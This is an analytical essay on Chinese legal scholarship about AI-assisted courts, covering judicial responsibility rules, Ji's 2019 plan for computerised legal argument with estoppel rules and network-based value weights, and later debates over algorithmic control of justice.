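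The Supreme People's Court filled some of the gap with an opinion on AI in 2022. In Chen and Xu's summary, AI output may serve only as a reference, judicial personnel make the decision, and whoever decides bears the responsibility. The work report of March 2026 states more bluntly that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. The news outlet Caixin presented this position as a "red line" in *Two Sessions* (2026).

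In November 2026 the court discussed draft opinions on AI-assisted trials. According to its account of the meetings, participants agreed that courts must enforce both the judge's responsibility for the trial and the leaders' responsibility for supervising it. Some wanted more specific safeguards, such as ethical tests before a system is used, monitoring while it runs and evaluation afterwards. Others asked for a separate chapter on prohibited uses and for more comments from frontline judges.

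### Can a judge exercise the responsibility?

The official rule addresses Ji's worry about excuses, because a judge who signs a bad judgment can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. But Ji also feared that judges would become unable to exercise their responsibility, and assigning blame does not give them the time or knowledge to find an error.

According to another passage in the March work report, the Supreme People's Court had made clear that a drunk driver remains criminally liable after switching on a driving-assistance system. That rule makes sense because the driver could have taken a taxi. A judge with a full docket and a legal deadline has no comparable alternative, because she needs more time for every case if she refuses to rely on the software.

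Strict responsibility may even encourage a judge to rely on the software. If she overrides it and is wrong, she has made the mistake alone, after a warning, and the platform has recorded it, whereas a mistake made by following the software is one her colleagues have made too. Since she is responsible for her cases for life, following the software can be safer even when she thinks it is probably wrong. Fan describes a similar paradox, in which closer supervision makes judges more responsible on paper but discourages the independent interpretation they are supposed to be responsible for.

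The rule also does little to hold the software supplier accountable. If only judges can bear judicial responsibility, a supplier whose program misled hundreds of them can say that it provided only a reference. The court may have a claim under its contract with the supplier, but the parties to the cases have no part in that claim.

Chen and Xu require more than a judge's signature. The judge must be able to understand the basis for the software's output, check the important facts and rules, and reject the suggestion. Courts could test whether judges meet this standard by planting errors in practice drafts and counting how many the judges find. They could also stop requiring judges to justify deviations from the software's suggestions to their superiors, and ask for reasons only in the judgment itself, where the parties can read them.

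Chen and Xu want the people affected by a case to be able to learn about and challenge any technical factor that influenced the judgment. They don't think lawyers and judges must disclose every use of AI, since a spelling check matters less than a sentencing recommendation. But if a judge concluded from a ranking of similar cases that eight months was normal, the defendant's lawyer needs to know which cases were on the list so that she can argue that her client's case is different.

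## How does Ji propose to keep legal argument in a computerised court?

A lawyer who knows how software influenced a case still needs a chance to argue against that influence. In 2019, Ji tried to describe court software that would give lawyers this chance. His plan has four parts: a protocol for exchanging arguments, a catalogue of legal principles, rules for choosing between principles that conflict, and numerical weights for the principles. The protocol and the rules could make a court's reasoning easier to follow and dispute, but the weights could make it harder. The table Ji uses to explain the weights also contains an error.

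### Interpretation and argument

Ji uses "legal interpretation" to mean that a judge combines a rule with the facts and deduces the result. If only one result follows, the decision is as legitimate as the rule. Computers are good at this kind of deduction. By 1986 British researchers had written the British Nationality Act as a logic program that could hold a simple dialogue about citizenship cases.

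But many rules allow more than one result, and decisions under them need another source of legitimacy. Ji finds it in legal argument (法律议论), the open exchange of claims, reasons and rebuttals through which parties and judges reach a justified decision. He borrows its ground rules from the Japanese legal philosopher Inoue Tatsuo. People have to defend a claim only to those who dispute it. Those who dispute it must give reasons, and either side may appeal to beliefs that both share.

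On this view, a decision is justified once nobody has an objection left. Few trials would end if courts took that literally, because the losing side usually still disagrees. It works better as a test of the procedure, under which a court should not decide while a serious objection remains unanswered.

Ji thinks court software threatens this exchange. Courts adopt the software to remove judges' personal preferences, but it fixes in advance which questions and methods count, so the parties have less to argue about and the judge has less to decide. The preferences of the people who built it then go unchallenged, because nobody can see inside the algorithm. The attempt to be perfectly objective thus produces a new and better-hidden subjectivity, which Ji calls the paradox of algorithmic dictatorship. The paradox does not apply to all software, since anyone could read the rules in the nationality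 program. A judge, whose mind is also opaque, still has to hear the parties and give reasons.

### A protocol for exchanging arguments

In computing, a protocol is a fixed set of messages that machines may send each other, with rules about their order. Ji wants something similar for lawsuits. Each step would have the parts that the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin identified in ordinary arguments. Take the kitchen worker who took 4,000 yuan from a restaurant that owed her wages. The opening step of her trial might look like this:

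| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The worker committed theft. |
| Facts | She took 4,000 yuan from the till. |
| Grounds | Secretly taking someone else's money is theft. |
| Proof | The criminal code and earlier judgments support this rule. |
| Rebuttal | The restaurant owed her more than she took. |

Every step also has a reliability value. The parties then continue with a limited set of moves. They can make a claim, concede, deny, cite a rule, offer an argument or a rebuttal, or withdraw. The worker's lawyer might concede that she took the money and cite a rule that calls for leniency when the victim has wronged the offender. The prosecutor could accept that rule but argue that another one takes priority. Other rules allocate speaking time and the burden of proof, and limit how much of the court's time the exchange can take. Ji draws here on Thomas Gordon's *The Pleadings Game*, a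 computer model of legal pleading from 1995.

The main benefit is that the software can flag gaps before the judge signs, for example if nobody has answered the point about the unpaid wages. But someone must decide what counts as a rebuttal and how reliable it is, and a defendant without a lawyer may not realise that the wages matter. The table also has rows only for reasons, while Ji's idea of argument is broader. He writes that people reach a shared understanding through emotional resonance as well.

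In Shenzhen, the language model writes reasons only after the judge has decided, when the parties can no longer reply. Liu and Li consider this sequence typical and expect it to last. Ji's protocol would collect the parties' reasons while their reasons can still change the result. A court could combine the two approaches by having the model list every rebuttal from the hearing, with the judge's answer to each.

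### Sixty-four starting points

The parties also need principles to argue from. HYPO, an early program for legal reasoning, took its arguments from past cases with similar features. Ji prefers a list of legal topics (法律论题), which are stock principles that an argument can start from. He reprints a list of 64 that the German scholar Gerhard Struck published in 1971. They range from "a later law repeals an earlier one" and "hear the other side" to advice to draw lots when something cannot be divided.

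Ji sees the list as basically a detailed version of the American philosopher Lon Fuller's eight standards for good law, which require, for example, that laws be public, clear and possible to obey. The comparison is unconvincing, because the examples in Ji's footnote cover only 26 of the 64 topics, and it is hard to see what "first come, first served" has to do with Fuller. The list is also repetitive. The presumption of innocence and the rule that doubts favour the defendant are separate entries, and three more entries concern interests of some kind. Ji admits that the list is untidy and calls it a subjective hypothesis.

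The list is good enough as a reminder for lawyers. The kitchen worker's lawyer could find an entry that allows exceptions in cases of extreme misfortune, and the prosecutor could answer with an entry on protecting society. But both entries are valid, and the list gives no reason to prefer either.

### Rules for choosing between principles

Ji still maintains in 2019 that a computer cannot set priorities between valid rules, so lawyers have to write the meta-rules themselves. He starts with good faith, a duty so broad that courts could abuse it, and breaks it down into narrower principles. One of these is estoppel, which stops people from going back on earlier statements or conduct that others have relied on. Following the Japanese scholar Nakano Teiichirō, Ji gives five meta-rules for it:

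1. Apply estoppel if the person who relied on the statement would lose more from the reversal than the person who made it would lose by keeping to it.
2. Apply it less strictly if the dispute depends on the true state of affairs more than on a fair balance between the parties.
3. There is a strong reason to apply it if the person who relied on the statement would otherwise have no legal remedy.
4. The reason becomes stronger if the earlier conduct went on for a long time.
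5. Even if estoppel would cause a considerable loss to the person who changed position, favour the other side if that person had an improper purpose or was grossly negligent.

Suppose the restaurant's owner spent a year promising to pay the kitchen worker's back wages and asking her not to sue, then refused to pay once the deadline for a claim had passed. If the court barred her claim, she would lose two months' wages, whereas allowing it would only make him pay what he already owed. She has no other remedy, and he kept up the promise for a year, perhaps just so that the deadline would pass. The second rule doesn't help him, because it is meant for disputes such as one over a child's parentage, where a court needs the truth whatever the parties once said.

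This is the most convincing part of Ji's plan. The rules set out the questions the case depends on, and each side can see how the court answered them and object. The rules aren't a calculation, since only the first compares two losses and the others mostly make a reason stronger or weaker.

### Weights from a network of topics

Ji proposes using arithmetic to resolve conflicts between broader values. The Japanese scholar Hirata (平田勇人) began working with mathematicians in 2006 on a "value function" for legal decisions. For civil cases, the function combines separate scores for four main standards: fairness, impartiality, speed and economy. The simplest version would multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Ji thinks that software simulating a legal judgment should maximise this function, so that the argument does not repeat itself endlessly.

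The difficulty is finding the weights, for which Ji suggests several sources. Experts could compare values systematically, using a method that the operations researcher Thomas Saaty developed for complex decisions. Developers could count how often a principle appears in legal argument, judgments, the press and online debate. Or they could draw a network of legal topics and measure how central each one is.

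For the network method, Ji uses six topics, here called A to F, with seven links: A–C, B–C, C–D, C–E, D–E, D–F and E–F. The simplest measure counts each topic's links, and C has the most, with four. A second measure, which the sociologist Phillip Bonacich devised for social networks, gives more weight to links with well-connected topics. Starting from these counts, each round replaces every topic's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. C's neighbours have 1, 1, 3 and 3 links, so C gets 8. D's neighbours have 4, 3 and 2, so D gets 9 and overtakes C.

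Ji explains that the calculation must continue past the first round until the proportions stop changing. He leaves out these further rounds and prints only the final values, scaled so that the highest is 1. The last row below is a recalculation from his links and does not appear in his article.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After one round | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
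| Final values, according to Ji | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Final values, recalculated | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Ji's 0.89 for C is 8/9, the value after a single round, which he seems to have mixed in with the final values for the other topics. Once the proportions have settled, another round must multiply every topic's value by the same factor, 1 + √3 (about 2.732). C's neighbours add up to 0.366 + 0.366 + 1 + 1 = 2.732, and D's to 1 + 1 + 0.732 = 2.732, so C shares first place with D and E instead of coming third. The mistake doesn't invalidate the method, but it exaggerates the difference between the two measures, which disagree only about whether C leads alone.

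A more serious weakness of the method is that the weights depend on how someone happens to divide the topics. If an editor split B into two topics, each linked only to C, the law would be the same, but C would now lead alone, with D and E about 11% behind. Because the entries in Struck's list overlap, it would produce many such accidental differences in weight.

Being well connected also doesn't make a principle weighty or just. A principle may have few links because nobody disputes it. Ji doesn't say exactly when two topics count as linked, only that the relation may be logical or rhetorical. A link between contradictory principles counts as much as one between principles that support each other.

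Ji cites an earlier example of this approach, a network study by Fowler and colleagues of 26,681 US Supreme Court cases decided between 1791 and 2005. They treated each majority opinion as a point and each citation as a link, ranked the cases by methods similar to Ji's, and checked the rankings against common sense and other measures. The study is good support for using networks to find influential cases. It supports linking topics less directly, because a link between two topics is somebody's opinion, while a citation is a recorded fact with a direction, from the later case to the earlier one. A high ranking also doesn't show that a decision was just, because courts may follow and cite a bad precedent for decades.

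Weights based on judgments would preserve any bias that judges share. Weights based on press coverage and online opinion would be worse, because they would bring into court a distortion that Ji warns about earlier in the article. Following the US judge Stephen Breyer, he says that people pay too much attention to dramatic dangers and too little to probabilities, and he recommends more expert and less political discussion of risk.

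Ji doesn't expect calculation to settle everything. He retells an ancient Greek story about a student of rhetoric who is to pay his teacher the second half of the fee after winning his first case. They dispute the fee in court. If the student wins, the court frees him from paying but the contract requires it. If he loses, the court orders him to pay but the contract doesn't require it. Ji compares such puzzles to the halting problem, Alan Turing's example of a question that no program can answer in every case, which is whether a given program will ever stop. He concludes that court software must leave room for argument.

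The comparison is loose, since Turing's proof does not show that human judges have special powers. A court could rule for the student and then let the teacher sue again, because the student would then have won a case. But someone had to think of this solution, and a lawyer could not propose it in a system that accepted only arguments its designers had foreseen.

### An objection from legal doctrine

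Many lawyers would hesitate to call this network mathematics law. In 2019 the criminal-law scholar Liu Yanhong, in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in AI legal research"), accused colleagues of chasing a fashion. According to Liu, some label ordinary machines such as cash dispensers as AI, and others discuss false problems, such as the legal status of Sophia, a robot that Saudi Arabia declared a citizen in 2017. Liu objects mainly that such work replaces legal doctrine, the systematic interpretation of existing law, with policy advice. In Liu's view, AI does not threaten the foundations of law and only requires lawyers to apply familiar principles to new situations.

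Liu Yanhong saw court AI as mostly a convenience, like the switch from handwritten to typed records, and thought its supporters had not asked why courts should use it. The comparison with typing no longer fits software that drafts legal reasons. Liu also shared Ji's fear that developers could hide legal scholars' prejudices or a company's interests inside an opaque algorithm.

The criticism does not name Ji, and it cannot be a reply to his article on legal argument, which came out later that year. The two scholars did, however, have state grants with the same title, and Ji published another article on AI in the same issue of *Oriental Law*. His estoppel rules would withstand the criticism anyway, because they are ordinary legal doctrine. The network weights are more vulnerable, since no doctrine makes the force of a principle depend on how many other principles it is connected to. The question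 of purpose is also difficult for Ji, who explains at length how to computerise legal argument but says little about why a court that can hold a hearing would need to.

### From legal knowledge to control of the code

Ji assumed that lawyers would have to organise legal knowledge by hand before a computer could use it to argue. A language model can now produce claims, grounds and rebuttals from a case file without this preparation. Lei (2025) asks in *Is There Still Room for the Application of Legal Methodology* whether lawyers' own methods of interpretation still have a role.

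Ji's rules are probably still useful, but more for testing the software than for building it. Li Ting (2023), in *人工智能时代的司法公正* ("Judicial fairness in the age of AI"), still proposes to embed legal argumentation in court systems. Chen and Xu leave more of the task to people and want lawyers to learn to turn a model's output into arguments that the other side can challenge. Ji's estoppel rules would help with this. If a model drafted a judgment in the dispute over back wages, the worker's lawyer could check which of the five rules the draft did not follow.

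Counting citations also calls for different safeguards from drafting reasons. At the Supreme People's Court's November 2026 meetings on its draft rules, one suggestion was to distinguish generative AI from AI that analyses big data.

Ji's interest has moved from what the software contains to who controls it. *The Transmutation of Sovereignty* (2025) describes a "smart court fever" in China that is rare elsewhere. Ji accepts that rules built into software can keep outsiders from interfering in judgments and can restrain the state. But he repeats that opaque algorithms make it easier to shift responsibility, and he now fears an "Algorithmic Leviathan", a state that rules through data and code, whereas in 2018 he worried more about software companies. The change brings him closer to Papagianneas, who found that court software strengthened court leaders.

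Ji also writes that large language models make it "meaningless" for people to design the features a program should look for, because the models learn these themselves. This removes much of the technical reason for his 2019 plan, although he does not draw that conclusion. The 2025 article contains no catalogue of topics and no value weights. His most recent essay, *加速主義* (2026) ("Accelerationism"), moves away from courts to examine thinkers who want to run the state like a company and let markets and algorithms decide instead of public opinion.

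His view of procedure has hardly changed. In 2025 he writes that due process means institutions that let people argue in freedom and equality, and "certainly not computer programmes". He accepts that procedural law often has to become code to work in a digital society, so he calls for technical due process alongside the legal kind. He also wants different AI systems to check each other. Technical due process would cover who writes the code, who controls the writers, and whether anyone must justify the code beforehand or correct it afterwards. These are good questions for a legislature, but Ji does not explain how the kitchen worker could raise them at her trial. The 2019 protocol at least gave her a way to object.
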